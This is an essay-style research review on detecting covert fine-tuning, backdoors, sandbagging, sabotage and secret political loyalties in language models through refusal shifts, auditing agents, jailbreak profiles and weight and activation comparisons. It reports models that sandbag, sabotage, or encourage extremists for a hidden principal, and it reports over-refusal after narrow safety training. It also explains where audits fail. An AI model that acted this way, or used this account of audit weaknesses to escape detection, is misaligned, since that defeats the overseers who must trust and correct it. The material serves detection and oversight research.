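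The evidence on reasoning training is weaker. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* reports that models that reason before they answer refused less, but those models also differed from ordinary chat models in many other ways. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and compare how often each version refuses.

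Whether refusals change probably depends more on what the reward favors than on the training method. Reinforcement learning can leave refusals unchanged when the reward concerns programming, but it can change them a great deal when the developer designs the reward to do so.

### When developers change refusals on purpose

OpenAI changed how it trains refusals for GPT-5. Its earlier models, such as o3, learned to either comply or refuse depending on how harmful the request seemed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the new training, which is based on whether the reply is safe instead of whether the request seems harmful. If a subject is dangerous only in detail, the model gives a general answer. If it has to decline, it explains why and suggests something safer. OpenAI also relaxed its rules on illegal activity, so the model can now answer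 a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of well-known methods.

During reinforcement learning, one scoring model rates each reply's safety, *s*, and another rates its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

A clearly harmful answer gets no reward, however useful it is, because *s* is zero. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but gets little reward, because *h* is low. A refusal that offers good alternatives can get much more, so training moves the model away from bare refusals.

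Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two models, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, that differed only in their safety training. On malicious requests, the two were about equally safe, but the new training raised the average helpfulness of the safe replies by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1. A reply can gain at most three points, so at least a third of the safe replies must have moved to a higher grade.

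The paper gives no refusal rates, but the rate of bare refusals could easily have fallen by tens of percentage points while the rate of harmful replies barely changed. Phrase matching could miss the change entirely. When asked to design a circuit for igniting fireworks, GPT-5 began with "Sorry" and declined to give specifications, then offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit model without numbers. A program that looks for apologies would count that reply as an ordinary refusal.

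The released models differed more. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe replies to malicious requests 10 percentage points more often than o3, and 9 points more often when the user's intent was unclear. The two also differed in design, training data and general ability, so the new safety training may not explain the whole gap.

Successive Claude models show smaller changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports the share of harmful requests that got a harmless reply, across 16 subjects and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the rate was 96.9% for Fable 5 and 94.7% for Fable 5.1. The margins of error were below one point, so the drop is probably real. Fable 5.1 also did worse than another recent model, Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the request but then add practical details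 meant to reduce harm, which the strict grading often counted against it.

Fable 5.1's rate rose from 94.7% to 99.5% with the system prompt from Anthropic's Claude app. Adding this page of instructions made more than twice as much difference as replacing the model. The effect was larger in simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout rose from 60% to 94%, although the margins of error were 14 and 7 points.

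Anthropic's tests also change between releases, and Anthropic notes that routine updates to the evaluation have changed the scores of earlier models. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives harmless-response rates of 98.8% for Opus 4.1 and 97.3% for Opus 4. These may not be comparable with Fable 5.1's 94.7%, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that Claude has become less safe.

A narrow policy change can also affect refusals far outside its subject. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. In their strongest version, refusals of the targeted requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three general sets of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe replies fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. The model also refused 74% of the safe prompts that sound dangerous, up from 2%. Someone who saw only those last two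 results would have little reason to suspect that the training was aimed at political manipulation.

The side effects depended heavily on the training data. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of similar political requests, one acceptable and one not, and added them to the training data. On new pairs, the model then refused 4.2% of the acceptable requests, down from 32.9%, but still refused 87.7% of the unacceptable ones, down from 91.9%. Two companies could adopt the same policy and end up with quite different refusal shifts if their training data differed.

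### Filters outside the model

Refusals can change without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a separate classifier that detected biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It was so broad that it kept Fable 5 from answering almost anything on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85% in its tests.

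Outside testers saw the effects of the original filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI, a testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On another benchmark, evaluators counted about 35% of tasks as refused. An investigator who could use Fable 5 only through Anthropic's products might have seen biology refusals fall sharply in August 2026 and suspected new training, even though the company had announced a change to the filter. Testing the weights directly avoids this mistake, but outsiders can't do that with a closed model.

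Many of these changes are much larger than the known effects of backdoors. The table compares the changes with the effects of backdoors implanted by Qi and colleagues and by Qi, Panda and colleagues. The scores measure different things, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| What changed | What the score counts | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 or Gemma | Harmful replies without the trigger | Up 0.2 to 6.1 points |
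| Claude Fable 5 replaced by Fable 5.1 | Harmless replies, no system prompt | Down 2.3 points |
| System prompt added to Fable 5.1 | Harmless replies | Up 4.9 points |
| o3 replaced by GPT-5's reasoning version | Safe replies to malicious requests | Up 10 points |
| Qwen3 8B trained to refuse political manipulation | Unsafe replies on general tests | Down 26.1 points |

Most of the deliberate changes made the models safer, so they could also cancel out a drop. If a company tightened its policy in the same release that somebody had backdoored, the overall refusal rate might stay flat or even rise. To find out whether refusals had risen less than they should have, an investigator would need the company's record of policy changes and a model trained under the new policy but without the suspect data.

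## How strong is a refusal shift as evidence?

None of the experiments with implanted behaviors gives both a detection rate and a false positive rate for a refusal test, so nobody can yet say how strongly a given shift points to a hidden agenda. The nearest measurement comes from research on customers who misuse the online services through which companies such as OpenAI have let them fine-tune models. A malicious customer can use such a service to remove a model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an AI auditor to catch these customers and measured how well it worked with different sets of tools. With one set, its only evidence was the models' replies to harmful requests.

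### Thirteen fine-tuned models

Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 GPT models through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduced published attacks, including a backdoor and the insecure-code training that causes emergent misalignment. Most of these eight become seriously harmful only under conditions that the attacker knows. The other five were benign models trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer (a general set of prompts and answers), protein sequences paired with diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested as teaching material.

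The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, was told to investigate each fine-tuning job and rate its risk from 0 to 10. With each set of tools, it audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. Any score at or above a chosen threshold counted as a flag, and the table shows the detection rate at two false positive rates.

The last column, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of an adversarial model scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a benign one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect test has an AUROC of 1.

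| What the auditor could use | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to the models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| All three of these | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| All three, with the requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
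| The full set of tools | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The second row is the closest to a refusal test. The auditor could send Qi and colleagues' harmful requests to the fine-tuned model and the original, then read each model's replies and see what share were harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor missed four out of five attacks. It did better when it only read the training data and didn't query the models. The data also made the other tools more useful, because the auditor could guess the attack and repeat the harmful requests under the conditions the attacker would use.

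More tools didn't always help. When the auditor had the tools in the fifth row plus an automatic summary of the whole dataset, detection fell from 47.7% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, though it rose slightly, to 59.5%, at 5%. With 100 benign audits, a 1% rate allows only one false positive, so one or two very high scores for benign models can cause a drop this large.

### Right about the model, wrong about the motive

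The auditor often gave the benign models high scores. In one report it gave the protein model a 6, partly because the model answered questions about biological weapons that the original model had refused, as long as they looked like protein analysis. The model also confidently named diseases for sequences it had never seen. It had been trained on 5,000 ordinary examples, and its other refusals were intact.

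The model trained on teaching material also got a 6. It wrote vulnerable code even for users who wanted an ordinary contact form, and it didn't warn them. The Kashmiri model got a 4 because it tried to answer a question about bomb-making in Kashmiri, though its answer was mostly gibberish. It still refused such requests in English.

The Alpaca model scored only 2 in its published report. It gave harmful replies to 7.3% of the standard requests, compared with 5.3% for the original model. With about 300 requests, chance alone would produce a gap that large around 30% of the time. But in another audit, the auditor disguised a request for ways to destroy property, and the Alpaca model supplied a list after the original had refused.

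These warnings were largely correct about the models' behavior. They count as false alarms because Egler and colleagues sorted the fine-tuning jobs by intent, while the auditor was told to assess danger. A company deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how dangerous it is, but an investigator looking for a saboteur needs to know the intent, which a danger score measures poorly. One of the eight adversarial models got a 6, the same score as the protein model and the teaching-code model.

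### What a flag does to the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result favors one explanation over another. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. With only the standard requests, the auditor's ratio at the stricter threshold was

19.4% / 1% = 19.4,

so a flag was 19.4 times as likely for an adversarial model as for a benign one. At the looser threshold the ratio was 5.9. To update a suspicion, the investigator multiplies:

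odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

If one model in 1,000 has been tampered with, the odds of tampering are 1 to 999 before the test. A flag raises them to 19.4 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. Equivalently, of 100,000 models, the test would flag about 19 of the 100 that were tampered with and 999 of the 99,900 that were not.

If one model in 100 is tampered with, a flag raises the probability of tampering from 1% to about 16%. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.194) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.81, so it lowers the probability only to about 0.8%.

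| Probability before the test | After a flag, standard requests only | After a clean result, standard requests only | After a flag, full set of tools | After a clean result, full set of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.08% | 5.3% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.8% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 8.3% | 86% | 4.7% |

*Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide to likelihood ratios in medicine. A ratio above 10 is a large and often conclusive increase in the likelihood of disease, and a ratio between 0.5 and 1 is a minimal decrease. The clean result fits the description of a minimal decrease. The flag's ratio of 19.4 is large by this guide, but if tampering is rare, the probability of tampering after a flag is only 1.9%, which is far from conclusive. Doctors usually start from a much higher probability because they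 test people who already have symptoms.

Nobody knows the right starting probability that a model was secretly tampered with. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, lists the difficulty of estimating this number as a limitation of the approach. For a model picked at random from a company's releases, 1 in 1,000 might be too high. If access logs show that an employee changed the training data without permission, 1 in 10 might be too low, and a flag would then make tampering more likely than not. The same refusal test is much more useful when there is already another reason for suspicion.

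According to the same guide, an investigator can combine several tests by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Two flags at 19.4 each would give a combined ratio of 376 and raise a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to 27%. This works only if the tests' errors are independent, which isn't true of repeated refusal tests. If harmless training weakened a model's refusals, a second set of harmful requests will probably show the same loss. A test that fails for different reasons, such as a search of the training data, would be a better second test.

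### How far to trust the 19.4

The ratio of 19.4 illustrates the arithmetic more than it estimates what a real investigation would find, because it depends on one false alarm in 100 benign audits. Even if those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate would extend to about 5.4%, and a rate that high would cut the ratio to 3.6. A flag would then raise a 1% probability to only 3.5%. The audits weren't independent, since they covered just five benign models, and a sixth might have had much weaker refusals than the others.

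The benign models' refusal rates also seem to have fallen unusually little, perhaps because of safeguards in OpenAI's service. Guo and colleagues trained 12 open models with low-rank updates on ordinary data, and a ten-point threshold would have flagged seven of them. With that many false alarms, even a test that detected every tampered model would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

The auditor's score also differs from a refusal threshold because Claude could consider what the replies contained. The published reports give a rough idea of how a plain threshold would have done. For seven of the eight adversarial models, the shares of harmful replies to the standard requests *without* the attacker's special conditions were 0.7%, 2.3%, 4.3%, 6.3%, 10%, 11% and 14.3%. For the five benign models, the shares were 1.7%, 2.3%, 7%, 7.3% and 7.3%.

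| Flag a model if its share of harmful replies exceeds | Adversarial models flagged | Benign models flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 of 7 | 4 of 5 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 5 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 3 of 7 | 0 of 5 | Too few models to calculate |

With a threshold of 2% or 5%, a flag would have been almost no evidence of secret fine-tuning. A threshold of 8% looks excellent, but someone who chose it after seeing the results couldn't expect it to work as well on the next 12 models.

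The test would still have failed if it had measured the change from the original model. The three adversarial models with the lowest shares of harmful replies all came from GPT-4.1, which gave harmful replies to 5.3% of the requests before any fine-tuning. By these figures, they refused about as well as GPT-4.1 or better. But when the auditor recreated the attackers' conditions, the share of harmful replies was between 31% and 84% in the six adversarial models whose reports give it.

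One pair of models resembled the case an investigator would worry about most, in which somebody adds a few malicious examples to a legitimate project. An adversarial model trained almost entirely on HelpSteer data and a benign model trained on HelpSteer both gave harmful replies to 2.3% of the standard requests. The two started from different versions of GPT, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a refusal test would not have distinguished them.

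The attacks also had a different purpose from a secret loyalty. Most were meant to make a model help with harmful requests, so a loss of refusals was the goal, even if it usually stayed hidden. A model can be trained to quietly favor one politician without becoming more willing to explain how to make a bomb. The detection rate for secret loyalties is therefore probably lower than 19.4%, and if it fell as far as the false positive rate, a flag would carry no information. The same problem arises in medicine when a likelihood ratio measured in one group is applied to another. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* warns that these ratios vary with the setting, earlier tests and the patients.

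The error could also go the other way. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and a newer auditor might detect more from the same replies, though it still couldn't find a change in refusals if there wasn't one.

### Decoys and false alarms

Auditors can be badly misled when benign models behave oddly. The best demonstration concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were benign, but the red team could make them behave oddly. A blue team then tried to identify the sandbaggers. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each benign model was.

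In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. It correctly classified one of the five models. It caught one sandbagger and missed the other, and it was more than 90% sure that all three benign models were sandbagging. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

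One of the benign models overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third had no strange habits. It was an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team had the same Llama model as its trusted reference, yet it estimated a 95% probability that the padded copy was sandbagging. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate.

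Taylor and colleagues caution that they had too few models to estimate error rates, and that the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence because of the game's rules. The red team also built its decoys to cause confusion, which isn't the aim of a company's ordinary fine-tuning. The blue team had no false alarms in an easier trial game, where the benign models had no such distractions. Still, the padded Llama is a warning for anyone comparing refusals, because even an unaltered model can appear to have shifted if the investigator has the wrong idea of how it should behave.

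In that game, the blue team trained the models to stop refusing, hoping that this would also make sandbaggers show their full ability. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but none of the models did better on the tests. Whatever produced refusals in the sandbaggers was apparently separate from whatever produced the hidden behavior.

Later work got a weak signal from the same two sandbaggers. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe behaviors it has learned. With this addition, 33.0% of the sandbaggers' responses described the model as sandbagging in some form, compared with 15.8% of responses from comparable models that had other hidden behaviors but didn't sandbag. A single such response has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 2%.

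Anthropic's researchers had more success with saboteurs that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. One benign version had learned internal company knowledge, and the other had also trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher correctly identified all five models after being given two hours to review the results.

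The automated scores alone would have distinguished only one of the three saboteurs from the two benign models. All five scored clearly worse than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an investigator who used that version as the reference would have accused them all. These scores measured misaligned behavior in general, not refusals, but the choice of reference model matters for a drop in refusals too. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores, some of which contained open sabotage or statements of intent. A refusal count provides no such evidence, because a harmful reply from a tampered model can look exactly like one from a model that lost its refusals by accident.

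### A cheap first check

A test this weak can still be worth running if it is cheap and nobody treats the result as conclusive. Egler and colleagues paid an average of about $1 per audit that used the training data and the auditor's own questions, compared with about $120 for the average fine-tuning job. A developer would also spend little to send a few hundred harmful requests to two models and have a third model judge the replies.

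Suppose a company has 1,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of which have been tampered with, and the test performs as well as the auditor did with the standard requests. It would flag about 12 models, two of them tampered with. Investigators could then read the training data and question people about 12 models instead of 1,000. The other eight tampered models would pass, so a clean result should never be a reason to skip a check the company would otherwise have made.

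The follow-up could also use AI. When a second auditor reviewed ten separate audits of a model and then investigated further, it caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false positives. A single auditor that could also read the training data and ask the model its own questions caught 5.6%, again with no false positives. The combined audit costs perhaps ten times as much as a single one, so it makes sense to save it for models that already look suspicious.

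The better argument for checking refusals is that a model that has started helping with dangerous requests is a problem whatever the reason. OpenAI and Microsoft already test fine-tuned models for harmful replies, without having to decide whether the customer meant any harm. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes tests in 13 categories, such as self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many replies in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar check, in which Microsoft tells the customer which kinds of harm exceeded the limit and asks them to review the training data.

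These checks can go wrong too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model had failed the safety tests although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same seed and settings, had passed. The reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again, but didn't explain the cause. The customer had to wait a day or two and try again, but an accusation of sabotage based on the same result would have been much harder to take back.

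A company can also restore lost refusals without knowing why they disappeared. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer restored sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved some benign models, so it worked better as a remedy than as a test for sandbagging. Refusals are about as easy to restore, but the repair could erase evidence of tampering, so a company that suspects tampering should first save a copy of the flagged model.

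## Can the pattern of a shift expose a hidden agenda?

An overall refusal rate doesn't show which requests a model stopped refusing. Two models' rates can each fall by ten percentage points because the models now comply with quite different requests, and the difference might be a clue to what each one learned. If harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals in a typical pattern, a departure from that pattern might reveal a hidden agenda. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving a tampered model a standard set of harmful requests, but several experiments have measured parts of what such a test would need.

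### Which subjects weaken most

Qi and colleagues used 30 requests from each of 11 categories, so they could compare how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in each. In all five runs, across two models and three datasets, refusals weakened most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. They think the developers' safety data may have covered some subjects better than others, although uneven pretraining text could also explain the pattern.

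An investigator could use this profile as a baseline for harmless fine-tuning, and be suspicious of a model that lost its refusals in other categories. But the profile comes from two models released in 2023 and from general-purpose datasets. If uneven safety data caused it, each developer's models will have their own weak categories, and the investigator would need a profile from that developer's own harmless fine-tuning runs.

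A shift that doesn't fit the usual profile could be innocent too. Egler and colleagues' protein model changed in a narrow and unusual way, losing refusals mainly on biological weapons, although its training data contained nothing harmful. A hidden agenda could also produce an ordinary-looking profile. Loyalty to a politician seems most likely to affect refusals of requests about political campaigning, and harmless training weakens those refusals anyway.

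Thirty requests per category are also too few. If 30% of the replies in a category are harmful, the standard error of the difference between two models is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points, so a gap has to reach about 23 points to meet the usual 5% standard. With 11 categories, chance also has 11 opportunities to produce a large gap, and correcting for that raises the bar to about 34 points. It would take around 340 requests in each category to make a ten-point gap significant. Pairing the two models' replies to each request would lower that number, but probably not to 30.

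### One request at a time

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tracked every request separately in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same post-training, including the same safety examples, and changed only the order of the examples between copies, which produced 150 finished models.

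Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's refusals. It answered each prompt 20 times, and an automated judge labeled each reply as a refusal or not. The model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates, one for each prompt.

Chang and colleagues measured how closely two profiles matched by calculating their correlation, which is 1 if the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. With only 20 replies per prompt, random variation would keep even two identical models below 1, so they corrected for it:

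corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂).

Here r is the measured correlation and each ρ is one model's reliability, estimated by comparing the profile from half of that model's replies with the profile from the other half, then adjusting the result for the full 20 replies.

| What differed between the two models | Average corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably beat one model and also reliably beat the other |
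|---|---|---|
| Order of the post-training examples | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining run, on the same data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Pretraining run and pretraining data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Reordering the post-training examples barely changed the profile, while a new pretraining run on the same data changed it a lot. The ranking in the table held for all 25 datasets. In the last column, a prompt is reliable if it gets past the model at least nine times in ten. Even between models with nearly identical profiles, a quarter of the prompts that were reliable on the first model fell below that mark on the second, so an investigator shouldn't draw strong conclusions from a handful of prompts.

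The models' overall non-refusal rates were less stable than their profiles. The order of the post-training examples accounted for about 19% of the variation in these rates. A profile might therefore reveal a difference that ordinary variation in the overall rate would hide.

The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a model's origin. Chang and colleagues took one finished model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for the closest profile among the other 75 finished models. The match always came from the same pretraining run. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, it was still correct 98% of the time. An outsider who can't compare checksums might use this method to check whether a deployed model comes from the pretrained model the company named, though Chang and colleagues tested it only on models with the same post-training.

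The judge made many mistakes on these prompts. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Such mistakes could exaggerate the match between models that give nearly identical replies, so two of the researchers labeled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. Models from the same pretraining run still matched better than models from different runs, but the gap was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels for the same replies.

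Another experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that a general weakening of refusals would change a profile's shape only slightly unless the weakening was large. They pushed one model's activations in both directions along the axis that controls refusal. With moderate pushes, the two resulting versions differed by 14 points in overall non-refusal rate, yet both profiles still correlated with the original at about 0.99. Pushing four times as hard moved the rate from 48% to 74% in one direction and 21% in the other, and the correlations fell to 0.88 and 0.87.

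If harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in a similarly uniform way, a small drop in refusals would leave the profile almost intact, but a large drop would distort it. A distorted profile would therefore not prove a hidden agenda. This is only a rough guide, because fine-tuning changes far more than one direction.

### Comparing a suspect with a retrained copy

The correlation of 0.984 provides a strict baseline if a company saved a snapshot from just before the suspect stage of training, along with the data and settings it says it used. An investigator could repeat that stage from the snapshot. If the company's account is complete, the retrained copy's profile should match the suspect model's almost exactly. A correlation of 0.90 would need an explanation, even though it is much higher than the 0.78 typical of models with different pretraining.

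The copy has to start from the saved snapshot. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the pretraining runs twice, with the same seed, data order and starting weights. Tiny differences in how the chips did the calculations still made the runs diverge. After post-training, models from the repeated runs correlated with each other and with the original at only 0.844 on average, not much higher than models from different seeds.

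These results don't show that covert training data would break the match. All 150 models had the same post-training data, and none had a hidden agenda. In a separate check, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with a different public collection and again found that models from the same pretraining run matched best. But they compared models that shared the new examples, so the check doesn't show how much changing the data shifts the profile.

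A narrow agenda might hardly change a model's pattern of refusals. Qi and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested it on 330 requests. Without the trigger, at most 20 of those requests could have started or stopped getting the most harmful kind of reply, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would have shown little.

The missing experiment is fairly simple:

1. Fine-tune one model on a legitimate dataset 20 times, changing only the seed.
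2. Do the same with examples of a hidden agenda added to the data.
3. Do it again with the same number of extra harmless examples instead.
4. Give all 60 models the same prompts, many times each, and compare their profiles.

The test would fail if the profiles of the models with the agenda were as close to those of the clean models as the clean models' profiles were to each other. If the extra harmless examples changed the profile as much as the covert ones, the test could reveal undeclared training but not its purpose. The profile would point to an agenda only if the covert examples changed it differently than the harmless ones did.

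This would take little compute with small models. Chang and colleagues used about 32 hours on a single H200 chip to train and test each 1-billion-parameter model, so 60 models would take around 1,900 chip-hours. It's unclear whether the result would hold for a large commercial model. Chang and colleagues found similar patterns at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, but tested nothing larger.

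In a real case, the investigator would also need enough clean copies to know how much they normally vary. If the suspect is another clean copy and is compared with n retrained copies, its chance of being the most extreme of the n + 1 models is 1/(n + 1). Reaching the 5% standard without assuming anything about how the correlations are distributed therefore takes 19 copies, which is a lot of retraining for a large model. Fewer copies could still reveal a big discrepancy, but with less certainty about the false positive rate.

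A retrained copy doesn't help if the declared data contains the covert examples, because the copy will learn the agenda too. The investigator then has to examine the data itself. Lamerton and Roger tried this by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were, from 1 to 5. When an eighth of the data taught the loyalty, seven conversations got a 5, and five of them were covert examples. When the share was about 3%, three got a 5, and one of them was covert. These covert examples openly encouraged political violence, so subtler ones would be harder to spot.

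### Changing only the name

An investigator can also compare a model's responses to two versions of the same request. If the model is secretly loyal to one politician, it should treat a request that helps that politician differently from the same request about someone else. General damage to refusals should affect both requests about equally, so this comparison avoids many false positives.

Lamerton and Roger tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to encourage extremists who supported a particular politician. They ran 20 automated audits that named that politician, the model's real principal, and 20 for each of four other politicians, with otherwise identical instructions. The audits that named the principal got clearly worse scores on three of the four scales of harmful or worrying behavior.

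They also used fixed prompts meant to make the model reveal its loyalty. It did so in 9 of 50 replies when the prompts named the real principal, and in 2 to 4 of 50 when they named any other principal. With samples this small, chance would produce a gap as wide as 9 against 4 nearly a quarter of the time. In their main audit, with three times as many replies, the rate for the real principal was 13%, compared with 18% here.

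In both tests, the auditor already knew whom the model served and what activated the loyalty. When the automated auditor knew only the principal's name, the results for the five politicians showed no meaningful difference. An investigator who knew neither would have to try every plausible combination. With 50 possible principals and 20 possible activation conditions, running 20 audits per combination would require 20,000 audits.

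The difference was much larger in conversations that closely matched the activation condition, where the model encouraged about 70% of the extremists who supported its principal and none of those who supported other politicians. The comparison can therefore work very well, but the hard part is finding the right kind of request.

The result also depends on which names an investigator swaps in. The version trained without negative examples sometimes encouraged supporters of other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the principal. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and in none of 11 about another. An investigator who swapped in only close allies of the principal could see little difference and wrongly conclude that the model had no political loyalty.

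Lamerton and Roger swapped the names only in the trained model, but ordinary models may also treat politicians differently. A better test would make the same swap in a reference model and calculate

(S_A − S_B) − (R_A − R_B),

where S and R are the shares of requests that the suspect and reference models fulfil, and A and B are the two names. A bias that existed before the suspect training cancels out, and so does a loss of refusals that affects both names equally. A positive result would still have possible innocent explanations. For example, legitimate training on recent news might change how a model responds to a politician who had just been involved in a scandal.

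The same method should work well for agendas that consist of refusing, like those Al Mamun and colleagues implanted. Someone who asked matching questions about the Democratic and Republican parties would soon notice if a model refused only one set.

### Looking inside the model

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, and they suggest that methods with access to the model's internals may work better. A company investigating its own model can use such methods, starting by comparing the old and new weights directly.

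Wang and colleagues made such a comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on 100 harmless examples that taught it to answer questions it had tended to refuse, which weakens refusals generally. As a control, they trained it on ordinary versions of the same questions with the same answers. They also trained it on two openly harmful datasets, then measured how similar the weight changes were:

cosine similarity = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

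where u and v list the changes from two training runs. A value of 1 means that the weights moved in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions were unrelated.

The refusal-weakening run and its harmless control had a similarity of 0.62. Both resembled the harmful runs to about the same degree, with similarities of 0.30 and 0.14 for the refusal-weakening run and 0.29 and 0.11 for the control. An investigator could hardly have told the two apart from these totals.

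Wang and colleagues then kept only the 5% of weights where the refusal-weakening run and the control differed most. On these, the similarity between the two fell to −0.06, and the refusal-weakening run was slightly more similar to the harmful runs than the control was (0.23 against 0.20, and 0.13 against 0.04). The similarity fell partly because weights that moved in opposite directions were more likely to be selected. The benign control was well matched, but the comparison shows only that part of the change pointed toward harmful training. It doesn't show what the model learned, and a secret loyalty might not resemble either harmful dataset.

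Comparing activations can reveal more about what a model was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens and translated it into the words it favored. They also added the difference to the model's activations while the model was writing. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words were about cooking and the model started to write recipes, although the web text was unrelated to cooking.

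The explanation seems to be overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by developing a bias toward baking that is present even when it processes unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias from three models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

They also gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could put five prompts to the models before and after fine-tuning. It identified the general subject or purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. In a smaller test, the agent did about as well when the "before" model was the plain pretrained version. This is a practical advantage over refusal rates, because a model from before safety training is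 a poor baseline for comparing refusals.

Minder and colleagues also found a weaker trace after ordinary training on a specialized subject, and little or no trace after broad chat training. But they didn't measure how often an investigator would wrongly accuse a harmless model. The trace shows the subject of the training more clearly than its purpose, so a legitimate cooking assistant might also produce a trace about baking. The traces mostly disappear when the training data are varied enough, so the method may miss a few covert examples in a company's large post-training dataset.

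In limited-parameter fine-tuning, Kane and colleagues briefly train a suspect model on open examples of a behavior. The method depends on how many weights the investigator lets change. If too few can change, neither the suspect nor a clean model learns anything, and if all can change, both learn the behavior easily.

In the five pairs that Kane and colleagues trained themselves, letting 5% of the weights change was enough to separate every model from its control, which had also been fine-tuned. For the seven AuditBench models, the control was an unmodified Qwen3 14B, so some of the difference could have come from extra training in general.

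The investigator doesn't always need a clean control model. Kane and colleagues also trained each of their five models on examples of all five behaviors. When only 5% of the weights could change, four of the models learned their own behavior almost fully, but not the other four behaviors. The fifth model, which left tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own.

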